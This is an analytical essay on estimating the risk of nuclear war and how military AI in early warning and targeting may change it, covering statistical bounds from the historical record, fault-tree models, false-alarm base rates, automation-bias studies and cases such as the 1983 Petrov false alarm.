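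Researchers disagree on how many crises there have been. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, including the one that did, the Second World War. The other 59 would give a ceiling of about 5 percent on the chance that any one incident leads to nuclear war. By the paper's account, Hellman's earlier work cites only three events that could have started a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Using those three raises the ceiling to 63 percent. Counting only the Cuban crisis raises it to 95 percent, which rules out almost nothing.

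Some crises were far more dangerous than others. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a review ordered by the US Congress, President Kennedy put the risk of war with the Soviet Union during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one-third and one-half. Eight such crises would all have to end peacefully to cast statistical doubt on even the lower figure. So the lack of a nuclear war since 1962 doesn't show that Kennedy was exaggerating.

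### Carrying the old record forward

Conditions changed during the 77 years, but the calculation treats each year as a draw from one unchanging process, like a roll of the same die. The National Academies describe how the United States moved from relying on bombers to a mixture of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, stopped keeping armed bombers in the air in the late 1960s, and took its remaining bombers off alert as the Soviet Union neared collapse. The number of nuclear-armed states also grew. Baum and colleagues object for similar reasons to the simplest historical estimate, one nuclear war in the 72 years to 2018. That one war, the Second World War, began before any country had nuclear weapons, whereas any future war would begin in a world that already has them.

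AI makes this problem worse. Suppose it has changed so much about how governments find weapons, judge warnings and make decisions that only the last three years are relevant. The ceiling then rises to about 63 percent a year. It rises because three years without a case are too little evidence to exclude even such an absurdly high chance, not because the danger has gone up. Militaries have only begun to adopt AI, so one could argue that the relevant number of years is closer to zero.

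Few people would throw away all the earlier history. A rough compromise is to count each of the 74 earlier years as a fraction of a recent one. At half weight, the effective number of years is 40 and the ceiling is about 7 percent. At one-tenth weight, the ceiling is 25 percent. No statistical procedure can find the right weight, because choosing it means judging how similar the future will be to the past, and there are no data from the future to compare.

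Using the past record to judge the risk of nuclear war once AI is involved requires a claim about why there has been no such war so far. The past years should count almost in full if whichever of the five explanations above is right still holds with AI, and for very little if AI removes the cause it describes.

Nuclear restraint has already lasted through several technological upheavals, including ballistic missiles and spy satellites, which is some reason to expect it to last through AI. But it is poor evidence, because silos and missile submarines mostly made retaliation more certain, and the worry is that AI will make it less certain. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, warn more generally that changes in technology and politics may make future conflicts less like past ones.

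### Can survivors trust their own record?

A more philosophical objection is that the years without nuclear war are not evidence of safety at all. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so anyone who looks back will find a history without one. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a blog post critical of this argument, illustrates it with the Cold War: even if humanity had destroyed itself in the 1960s in 99 percent of possible worlds, everyone able to ask about it would live in the other 1 percent. Philosophers call the histories that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow". Baum and colleagues accept a form of the argument and conclude that the real risk is higher than the historical frequency suggests.

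The objection is much weaker for a war that most people would survive, and a short calculation shows how much weaker. Let Q be the chance of a quiet record, (1 − p)^n, and let s be the share of observers who would remain after a war. Across all the possible histories, the proportion of observers who look back on a quiet one is

Q / (Q + (1 − Q) × s).

If nobody survives, s is zero and the proportion is 100 percent however dangerous the world was, so observers can learn nothing about the danger from the quiet record. If everyone survives, the proportion is Q and the original ceiling of 3.8 percent stands. Between these extremes, the correction is surprisingly small. With the proportion set to 5 percent and a record of 77 years, the ceiling is 4.6 percent a year if half of all observers would survive, 6.6 percent if a tenth would, and still only about 12 percent if one in a thousand would.

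Kaysen's 1961 plan, if it had worked, would have killed up to a million people and left billions alive who could have recorded it. A disarming strike that provoked full retaliation could kill far more, and the famine that might follow could kill even more. But the selection effect becomes overwhelming only when almost nobody survives.

A participant in *Nuclear war anthropics*, an online discussion, replies that a war could distort the record without causing extinction, because it would destroy universities and leave fewer of the survivors interested in such questions. This is a reason to set s below the share of people who survive. It doesn't support the strong claim that the record is worthless, since the ceiling remains informative even when s is one in a thousand.

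Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that the historical record is not biased in this way even for catastrophes that would kill everyone. A standard example on his side of the debate is a prisoner who survives a firing squad. She could never have observed her own death, but she still has good reason to suspect the guns held blanks. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but the case of disarming strikes doesn't depend on it.

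### Building an estimate from smaller steps

Engineers who study nuclear power plants also have few disasters to count, so they break a disaster into smaller failures, some of which have happened often enough to measure. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backward to the combinations of events that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen to cause the disaster, and adds up the rates of routes that could each cause it alone.

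Hellman's 2008 model, as Baum and colleagues describe it, estimates the yearly chance of full-scale war by multiplying four numbers. Events that could start a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis happen 0.06 times a year, or three times in 50 years, and a third of them become such crises. The chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon and the chance that this leads to full-scale war are each between 10 and 50 percent. The low values give a 0.02 percent chance of full-scale war per year, and the high values give 0.5 percent. Only the first two numbers come from history, and the ranges for the other two account for the entire 25-fold gap between the results.

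Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a more elaborate model of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires what it believes is a counterattack. They based it on the American warning procedure:

1. A signal from one sensor system leads to a Missile Display Conference, where operators investigate.
2. If a second sensor system seems to confirm the signal, officers hold a Threat Assessment Conference.
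3. If they have high confidence in the warning, a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president, who decides whether to launch.

Between 1977 and 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 of the first kind each year and none or two of the second. Nobody knows of an American case that reached the third step, and Barrett and colleagues found only one Russian equivalent, in 1995. They assumed Russian procedures resemble American ones, gave each uncertain number a range, and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

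The average result was a 2 percent chance of inadvertent war each year, and the median was 0.9 percent. Ninety percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent, so the top of the range is 350 times the bottom. Assuming that leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis lowered the average to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

They also used the same formula to calculate a ceiling from the record and compared the model with it. The 37 years from 1975 to 2012 give a ceiling of 8 percent a year, and the model's average is well below that. But they concede that many readers will think 8 percent is too high for a useful test, and those readers are right, because a model could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction and still have a good chance of passing.

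### The objection that the inputs are guesses

The most important number in the model is the chance that a president who receives a convincing false alarm will launch. Barrett and colleagues had no cases of such an alarm during a crisis, so they treated every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For calmer times they had one case, from 1995, in which Russia did not launch, and their method gives an average chance of one-third. This is Laplace's rule again, applied to a single step of the model. The fault tree therefore moves the zero-case problem to its last step, the decision to launch, without removing it.

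Oddly, the risk estimated by this method would fall by less than half if false alarms were half as common as assumed. Fewer alarms would mean fewer that officers had caught in time, so the formula would give each alarm a higher chance of reaching the president.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They expect that they overestimated some inputs, but also that their model leaves out many ways for things to go wrong, and they advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to specific values. In the 2018 paper, Baum, Barrett and Robert de Neufville described 14 routes to nuclear war but declined to assign probabilities to them, because that would take "considerable guesswork". Experts also disagree about how close the past incidents came to war. Some historical studies conclude that many nearly ended in war, while Bruno Tertrais argues that none has come close since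 1945.

Lakkaraju and colleagues call this kind of problem the complexity-scarcity gap, meaning that the situation is too complex to model from first principles and too rare to model from historical data. They address it by having people play many games to generate new data.

Defenders of fault trees reasonably reply that the models are better at comparing policies than at predicting war. In Hellman's chain, halving the number of events that could start a crisis halves the risk of war, whatever the last two numbers are. Barrett and colleagues used their model this way, estimating that the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time to check a warning. One can doubt both figures and still think the change would help.

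This works less well for AI, because the guesses cancel out only when a policy changes just one part of the chain. An AI warning system might reduce the number of false alarms but also make presidents more likely to believe the ones that remain. Working out whether that raises or lowers the risk requires the number that nobody has.

### What the National Academies concluded

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed these methods but made no estimate of their own. They found little direct evidence for calculating the probability of nuclear war and said that expert opinion is often all an analyst has. They called the value of an overall risk figure for policy "unclear". They were more positive about narrower questions, such as whether a communications system will work, and concluded that comparisons between options may be more useful to decision-makers than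 absolute numbers. But they noted that calculating a relative risk generally requires an absolute one first, so comparisons can still depend on guesses.

The National Academies' follow-up volume, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), found that the US government had made few attempts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. RAND had likewise found no consistently used American method for assessing the risk of inadvertent war. The main exception in the 2024 review was a US Strategic Command assessment called Risk of Strategic Deterrence Failure. The command's staff update it daily for each nuclear-armed adversary, and officials briefed it directly to the president at least twice early in the crisis over Ukraine. The assessment is qualitative, so it produces no probability to compare with the estimates above, and its official scope excludes accidental launch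 and the effects of AI.

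## What is unknown about military AI, and why

Researchers have no data on a war between nuclear powers, and they also know little about which AI systems militaries already use, how well they work and how far officers trust them. Some of this information is classified, and some will accumulate as the systems age, so what researchers can do about a gap depends on its cause.

### Five causes of missing data

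Some data is missing because the events in question have never happened. For example, no warning satellite has ever recorded a nuclear attack. Researchers therefore have only substitutes, such as simulations and wargames.

In other cases, the records exist but a government keeps them secret. Hays notes that no unclassified details of the electronic locks on modern US warheads are available, and that older editions of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters said more than newer ones about how launch orders travel. Declassification and testimony from retired officials would help, but testimony may not settle the facts, since even the designers of Perimeter disagreed about what they had built.

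A system may also be too new to have a record. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, described software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and persistent concerns about how to govern them. Time and testing will fill this gap, although every major update makes some old results out of date. Early promises are a poor substitute for a record. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, reported that by November some early results in the US services had fallen short of the hype.

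What counts as AI also keeps changing. Horowitz describes an "AI effect", in which people stop calling something AI once computers can do it, as happened with chess. By the 1970s, American warning satellites were automatically detecting the infrared signature of missile exhaust, which Hays calls a precursor of today's pattern recognition. Researchers have about 50 years of experience to study if they count that as AI, but very little if they count only machine learning. Official terms have changed too. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Researchers can avoid most of this confusion by recording what a system does and what a human still has to do.

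Finally, there may be plenty of records, but only from conventional war. The American use of AI against Iran in 2026 is the main recent example. More such records won't help much without an argument about which parts of conventional experience carry over to a nuclear crisis.

These causes often overlap. The targeting software used against Iran is new, largely secret, and conventional rather than nuclear, so publishing every file on it would remove only the secrecy.

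### What is public about AI in nuclear command

In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. Other accounts seem to contradict him. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) said that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, but named NC3 cybersecurity as an area where work continued. Hays reports that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered data. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be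 a missile.

Whether AI is "directly" integrated into NC3 depends on how NC3 is defined. Software that cleans up radar data before an officer sees it may count as part of NC3 or as something that feeds into it. Shanahan himself considers indirect integration all but certain. The claim "there is no AI in NC3" could therefore be true on a narrow definition even if AI shapes most of the information that reaches the president.

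The most detailed public plan is for the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the Pentagon was looking for AI to reduce confusion in missile defense. The Ukrainian technology site InternetUA listed the requirements in *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026). The software should combine live video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports, some of them classified, and issue alerts with a confidence rating. The display should reflect new data within five seconds, preferably two. Automated command systems should be able to receive the same output, so a human need not be the only recipient.

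These are requirements for developers, and they don't show what any finished system can do. They concern missile defense, but the same radars and satellites can also be used for nuclear warning.

Almost all of this evidence is American, because the United States publishes testimony, contracts and requests to industry. North Korea, one of the states that Horowitz expects to take more risks with AI, publishes almost nothing about its nuclear command. We can therefore infer little about such states from evidence that the Pentagon is cautious.

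### What recent wars have and have not revealed

More is known about AI in conventional war. Scharre and Depp say that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Agahi reports that AI helped identify potential targets there and made targeting much faster. So there is now little doubt that a major military will use AI in a large war, or that speed is part of its appeal.

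The war provided much less evidence about accuracy. On February 28, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi discusses the strike as a warning about relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. But the death toll is not enough to establish whether a program chose the wrong building, someone gave it bad information, or a person made the error without using the program. To find out, researchers would need a log of what the software recommended, what data it used, and what each officer checked before approving the target.

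A wider study would need the same log for ordinary strikes. If officers accepted 95 percent of an AI system's recommendations, they might have checked carefully and found the system usually right, or approved almost everything without looking. Researchers would need the cases where the system was wrong to distinguish between these explanations, and outsiders have no count of those cases.

Even complete records from Iran would leave a gap, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and American planners did not have to ask whether a strike would make its leaders fear losing their deterrent. India and Pakistan, whose large conventional exchanges Hays mentions, are a closer match because both have nuclear weapons. Records of what each side's warning systems showed, and how its officers interpreted them, would help researchers more than a much longer list of targets in Iran.

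### Promises of human control

Governments have said more about what AI will not do. On November 20, 2026, after a summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

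| Statement | Mentions AI? | Mentions nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper by France, Britain and the US, 2022 | No | Yes |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023, final text | Yes | No |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| US defense law for fiscal year 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | Yes | No, only "major" military actions |

Shanahan points out that a draft of the Political Declaration included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, which the final version dropped. Horowitz counts the 2022 paper among statements that states will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions, but the paper commits states only to human "control and involvement", which would still allow extensive use of AI. By Horowitz's count, China, France, Britain and the United States have made some such commitment, while Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North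 Korea have not.

The 2026 understanding is broader than the 2024 one because it includes conventional operations. It is also looser, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after three seconds counts as "involved". A week after Bessent spoke, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

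The two leaders may also have meant different things by it. Xi had been pressing for AI to stay "always under human control" since at least September, according to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi made a similar call in Shenzhen, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

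Even if the text were clearer, compliance would be hard to check. Satellites can photograph a missile silo and inspectors can count warheads, but neither can show whether an officer weighed the evidence or repeated what the software displayed. A government could also install different software the day after passing an inspection. A promise of human control is therefore evidence of what a government wants others to believe, and perhaps of what it intends, but it is very weak evidence of what happens in a command center.

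This matters even if everyone keeps their word. Shanahan warns that merely believing a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilizing. If that belief is false, an honest government has no good way to correct it.

Two arrangements between the United States and China might produce some data. In September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, and their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Horowitz had suggested a similar arrangement for military systems, modeled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Reports of malfunctions would be valuable, but each side would choose what to report and would have the most reason to hide the worst cases.

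The other is an internal government rule. Shanahan wants US leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that informs nuclear options. This would leave a record for investigators and, eventually, historians, though it wouldn't reassure a rival.

### Warning software has no attacks to learn from

AI detectors also have a data problem, because they need examples to learn from. Engineers have real examples of single missile launches, because countries test missiles and launch satellites. Agahi describes how software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

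A nuclear attack would look different from a test. It might involve hundreds of missiles, decoys, jamming and damaged sensors, and Hays notes that nuclear explosions can disrupt radio signals. Engineers would have to simulate all of this, which means deciding what an attack looks like, and the detector may learn peculiarities of the simulation that a real attack would lack. Testing it on more attacks from the same simulation would not expose the mistake. An enemy planning a surprise would also have good reason to avoid the patterns the engineers expected.

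Even a detector that works as advertised would produce alarms that are hard to interpret. Let a be the chance of an attack on a given day, f the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, and d the chance that the system detects a real attack. The chance that an alarm is real is then

d × a / (d × a + f × (1 − a)).

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, the daily chance of a false alarm is 1 in 10,000, and the system detects 99 percent of attacks. In a million days, or about 2,700 years, there would be about 10 attacks, and the system would detect nearly all of them and raise about 100 false alarms. About 10 of the roughly 110 alarms would be real, so an officer who sees an alarm should think it about 9 percent likely to be an attack.

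| Daily chance of attack | Daily chance of false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

A daily chance of attack of 1 in 10,000 comes to 3.6 percent a year, close to the highest yearly risk consistent with the record since 1949. Even at that risk, an alarm would be as likely to be false as real. Better detection barely helps, since even a system that never missed an attack would leave the earlier estimate of the chance that an alarm is real at 9 percent. Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would raise that estimate to 50 percent.

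The bottom row represents a severe crisis, when an officer might put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100. An alarm from the same machine is then almost certainly real, provided that crises don't also cause more false alarms. Whether to believe the alarm therefore depends heavily on a political judgment about the chance of war. Agahi similarly argues that AI may recognize a launch but lack the political and military context needed to judge the threat. The confidence ratings required on the Pentagon's new alerts have the same problem. A rating of 90 percent could mean that the object is probably a missile or that the country is probably under attack, and only the first can be checked against many real cases.

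If a second sensor system with the same error rates also reports an attack, and its errors are independent of the first system's, the chance that the attack is real rises from 9 percent to about 99.9 percent. If both signals pass through one program that misreads them in the same way, the second alarm adds almost no evidence. Software that merges data from many sensors could therefore weaken the protection of having several sensors, unless its designers keep a separate path for each.

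These rates are all hard to confirm. By the same formula that gave the yearly ceiling on attacks, showing with 95 percent confidence that false alarms occur on no more than 1 day in 10,000 takes about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. A system that only just met this standard would probably fail the test, because it would average three false alarms in that time. To have an even chance of passing, a system would need a true rate of about 1 day in 43,000. Confirming the 99 percent detection rate in the same way would take about 300 real attacks, all of them detected.

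### Do officers trust the machine too much?

The low chance that an alarm is real would matter less if officers were suspicious of alarms, as Petrov was in 1983, but experiments on automation bias suggest that many people would not be.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students watch a set of gauges during a simulated flight, some with a computer aid and others without. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

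Students in a laboratory differ greatly from missile-warning officers. Mosier and colleagues (1998) tested a more comparable group, 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. At one point the computer falsely reported an engine fire, while the other instruments showed a normal engine. All the pilots who faced this event shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Their experience didn't prevent the mistake, and their false memories suggest that an officer's later account of whether he checked the evidence may be unreliable.

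Requiring two people to agree, as nuclear procedures often do, may protect against automation errors less than it seems. In a study of two-person crews published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss problems the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong directions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong directions, but not less likely to miss unreported problems.

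Other findings are more encouraging. In another experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people made fewer of these errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Few people are more accountable than a nuclear watch officer. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some of their 24 participants see an automated aid fail during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Horowitz argues that militaries have strong incentives to provide this sort of training.

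The stakes may also make people more skeptical. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew nothing about AI leaned slightly against trusting it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew the most. These results fit Horowitz's theory of how trust changes with experience, but he helped run the test, and it compared different people at one time instead of following the same people as they learned.

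These studies have good internal validity, especially the ones that randomly assigned people to work with or without an aid. They show that people, including professionals, can trust an aid too much, and that training can reduce this. But they can't be used to estimate the share of nuclear officers who would pass on a convincing false alarm, which is the number that matters most here, because the stakes differ. A pilot who wrongly shuts down one engine can usually land on the others. An officer who knows that his report could start a nuclear war might be far more careful, or might be too frightened of missing a real attack to dismiss the alarm. Petrov's decision shows that an officer can distrust the machine, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often officers would.

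### What testing and exercises can supply

Militaries have real data from about 70 years of automated warning. Hays traces automated warning to SAGE, an American air defense network begun in the early 1950s that used large computers to process radar data, and to the missile-warning radars that followed. Since then, operators have seen test launches, rocket launches, failed sensors and several serious false alarms, all of which engineers can use to check new software.

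Recordings make the 82-year test more feasible. Engineers with 50 years of satellite recordings could run a new program through all of them in far less than 50 years. If it raised no false alarms, they could be 95 percent confident that it would raise one on fewer than about 1 in 6,000 similar days. This only works if they haven't used the recordings to train the program and if the new sensors produce similar data. Even then, they would learn most about how the program performs on calm days.

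Some uses of AI need no examples of attacks. Agahi suggests that software could look for unusual sensor readings that point to a malfunction. Technical failures have caused several false alarms, and warning systems produce ordinary readings every day, so the software would have plenty of data to learn from. The case for using AI here is much stronger than the case for letting it decide whether an attack is under way.

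A lack of data can also restrain militaries. Horowitz reports that doubts about validating AI for critical uses are a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. This caution is reassuring as long as the people who demand testing can delay deployment, but less so if a government fears that its rival is moving faster.

Unlike recordings, exercises show how officers, software and procedures behave together. Shanahan calls them "crucial, yet insufficient" because no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, where a small error in one program could pass through several others before it reaches a leader. Testing each program separately could miss that error.

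## Historical analogies, expert judgment and fictional scenarios

Exercises can't recreate a real nuclear crisis, so much of the writing on AI and nuclear war relies on past accidents, expert opinion and fictional scenarios. Critics often dismiss the conclusions as speculation. The term is more useful if it means a claim whose key steps no available observation could yet disprove, rather than just a claim the critic doesn't believe.

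The claim that AI will find a country's mobile missiles, and so tempt its enemy to strike first, has two parts. A military could test the first part by hiding some trucks and having the software search for them. The second part is about what a leader would do if the software found the missiles, and nothing anyone can observe today would show it to be false. The claim as a whole is therefore speculation.

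Speculation can be true, and some of it is much more careful than the rest. A careful writer sets out each step, checks the ones that can be checked and says what would change their mind. New observations can also show whether speculation was right. American estimates of the Soviet missile force were largely speculation in the late 1950s, until satellites photographed the launch sites.

### The false alarm of 1983

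Writers who warn against AI in early warning often cite the Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives the technical background. Soviet radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of incoming warheads. To double that time, the Soviet Union had just begun to rely on Oko satellites, which watched American missile fields for hot exhaust. Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow that checked the satellites' warnings. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing all 269 people aboard, and Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise planned for that autumn was cover for an invasion.

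Shortly after midnight, the satellite on watch was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometers up. Its designers had it view the missile fields at a very low angle so that the long path through the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But that night the satellite, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were lined up, and high clouds over Malmstrom probably reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a "guess". The next year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite that saw the same fields from a different angle, which fits this explanation.

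The system reported one launch, then another, and eventually five. According to Philipp Rombach's chapter in *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov doubted it and reported a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the satellites had been rushed into service and often malfunctioned. Their optical telescopes also showed no missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

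It is hard to know how much depended on Petrov, who is famous as the man who saved the world. He remembered General Staff officers calling to ask for more information, so the warnings may have reached them automatically. Forden and colleagues find it unclear who could have ordered a launch. Rombach thinks Soviet leaders would probably have waited another 10 to 15 minutes for the radars to confirm the attack.

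The Petrov case bears on AI only if a modern system could encounter conditions its designers had not foreseen, and if its operators would have reasons for doubt that were not in its data. An AI detector could easily encounter such conditions. If its training data contained no night with that alignment of sun, cloud and satellite, it would be as unprepared as Oko was. It is less clear that the operators would have extra information. Petrov's distrust of the satellites was not available to the computer, but a modern system could be given the radar data, which showed no missiles. Rombach argues that software combining all the sensors might have reached Petrov's conclusion, and he quotes other scholars who think a machine-learning system would have reported an attack. Both views are speculation, since nobody can rerun that night. Testing a modern detector on the night's sensor recordings, if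 Russia still has them, would settle part of the question.

The comparison also weakens with time, because Russian engineers have since changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

Petrov's main argument could also fail on another occasion. He assumed that a nuclear war would start with a massive attack, but in 1961 Kaysen proposed a small one, designed to arrive with little warning. An officer who reasoned as Petrov did might dismiss a real attack of that kind.

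### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq involved the Patriot, an American air defense system. In late March, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an Iraqi missile that homes in on radars. The signal that should have identified the jet as friendly was faulty or switched off. The battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, so its crew had to approve the shot, and they did.

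After the first accident, Patriot crews put their launchers on standby as a precaution. The computers could still select targets automatically, but the launchers would not fire. On April 2, electromagnetic interference created a false missile track at another battery. Someone switched the launchers from standby to ready, which by then "was tantamount to an order to fire", according to Rombach. The battery shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet, an accident that the standby precaution had helped to cause.

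These accidents are relevant to nuclear warning if warning officers, like Patriot crews, have little time, cannot see the target and tend to accept the computer's assessment. Officers who watch for missiles can't see a distant warhead, and experiments on automation bias suggest that they might defer to the computer. But a Patriot crew that hesitates may be killed within a minute, so firing when in doubt can be sensible for them. Several people have to review a nuclear warning, and usually check it against a second type of sensor, before anyone can act on it.

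The Patriot cases are better evidence about conventional air defenses in a crisis between nuclear powers, where shooting down the wrong aircraft could start the fighting. But the two errors date from 2003, and Rombach points out that air defenses have since engaged large numbers of real missiles and aircraft over Ukraine and Israel, from which engineers can learn much more about current systems.

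In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a highly automated combat system, so the case often appears in discussions of automation, but Rombach lists it among human errors. The US Navy's investigation supports him, because it found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending toward them. Trusting the computer more would have helped in 1988, but trusting it did harm in 2003, so the three shootdowns can't support a general rule about whether to believe the human or the machine.

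More broadly, Rombach complains that scholars return to the same few accidents and films so often that these determine what everyone imagines AI will do. Debate then centers on doomsday machines and frightening alarms, and neglects duller uses such as predicting when equipment will need repair. He is right about the imbalance. He recommends more technical analysis of specific systems, but much of the information this would require is secret, which is one reason people cite Petrov.

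Some writers compare AI with the atomic bomb. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the comparison is partly useful, but a rival's AI breakthrough would be harder to detect. British and American aircraft collected radioactive samples that revealed the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but nothing similar would reveal that a rival had built a far more capable AI. Lessons from 1949 about how governments respond to a rival's breakthrough therefore apply only if governments learn of it.

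### Which cases come to light

Nine nuclear-armed states make 36 possible pairs, but research on how such states behave in a crisis relies heavily on two: the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, notes this problem in research on the paradox, the idea that nuclear weapons deter all-out war but make smaller conflicts more likely. Researchers who choose pairs because they had many small conflicts can't use those pairs alone to show that nuclear weapons cause such conflicts, and would also need to study nuclear-armed pairs that had few or none.

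Neither pair closely resembles the United States and China, the focus of most writing about AI and nuclear war. The Soviet and American arsenals were roughly equal for much of the Cold War, and India and Pakistan share a long land border. China's arsenal is smaller than that of the United States, an ocean separates the two countries, and their most dangerous dispute is over the island of Taiwan.

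The record of false alarms has a different gap, because researchers can count only the alarms that became public. Suppose they know of five serious ones, all caught in time. By the formula used earlier for quiet years, the chance that such an alarm leads to war could be as high as 45 percent. If there were 50 and officers caught them all, the upper limit would fall to about 6 percent. Secret alarms would therefore mean that warning systems fail more often than we think, but also that people are better at catching the failures. Risk models based on close calls need to include both how often false alarms occur and how likely one is to lead to war.

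The historical record has another bias, which releasing more files cannot fix. There has never been a nuclear attack on a country with a warning system, so every alarm of such an attack has been false, and an officer who ignored them all would have been right every time. Cases like Petrov's therefore make doubt look wise, but they don't show how often a skeptical officer would dismiss a real attack.

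### How well experts forecast

Specialists might do better than any single analogy because they can weigh many cases at once, but this is hard to check. A proper experiment on ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years to produce a result, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few long-term tests of forecasts. It compares forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 with what had happened by 2022. It scores each forecast as (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

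Specialists averaged 0.034 when predicting which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, and other forecasters averaged 0.057. When specialists thought a country more likely than not to do so, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. Specialists did no better than the others at predicting changes to national borders. A commentary on the results, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, concludes that "expertise appears overrated". The evidence is too limited to conclude much, since only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status.

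The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Specialists on nuclear proliferation said 11 percent on average, and the others said 18 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better than the others, but a forecast of zero would have scored best. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the specialists would have scored worse than the others if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007. The answer form allowed only steps of 10 percentage points, which was too coarse for rare events. A forecaster who believed the chance was 3 percent had to choose between zero and 10.

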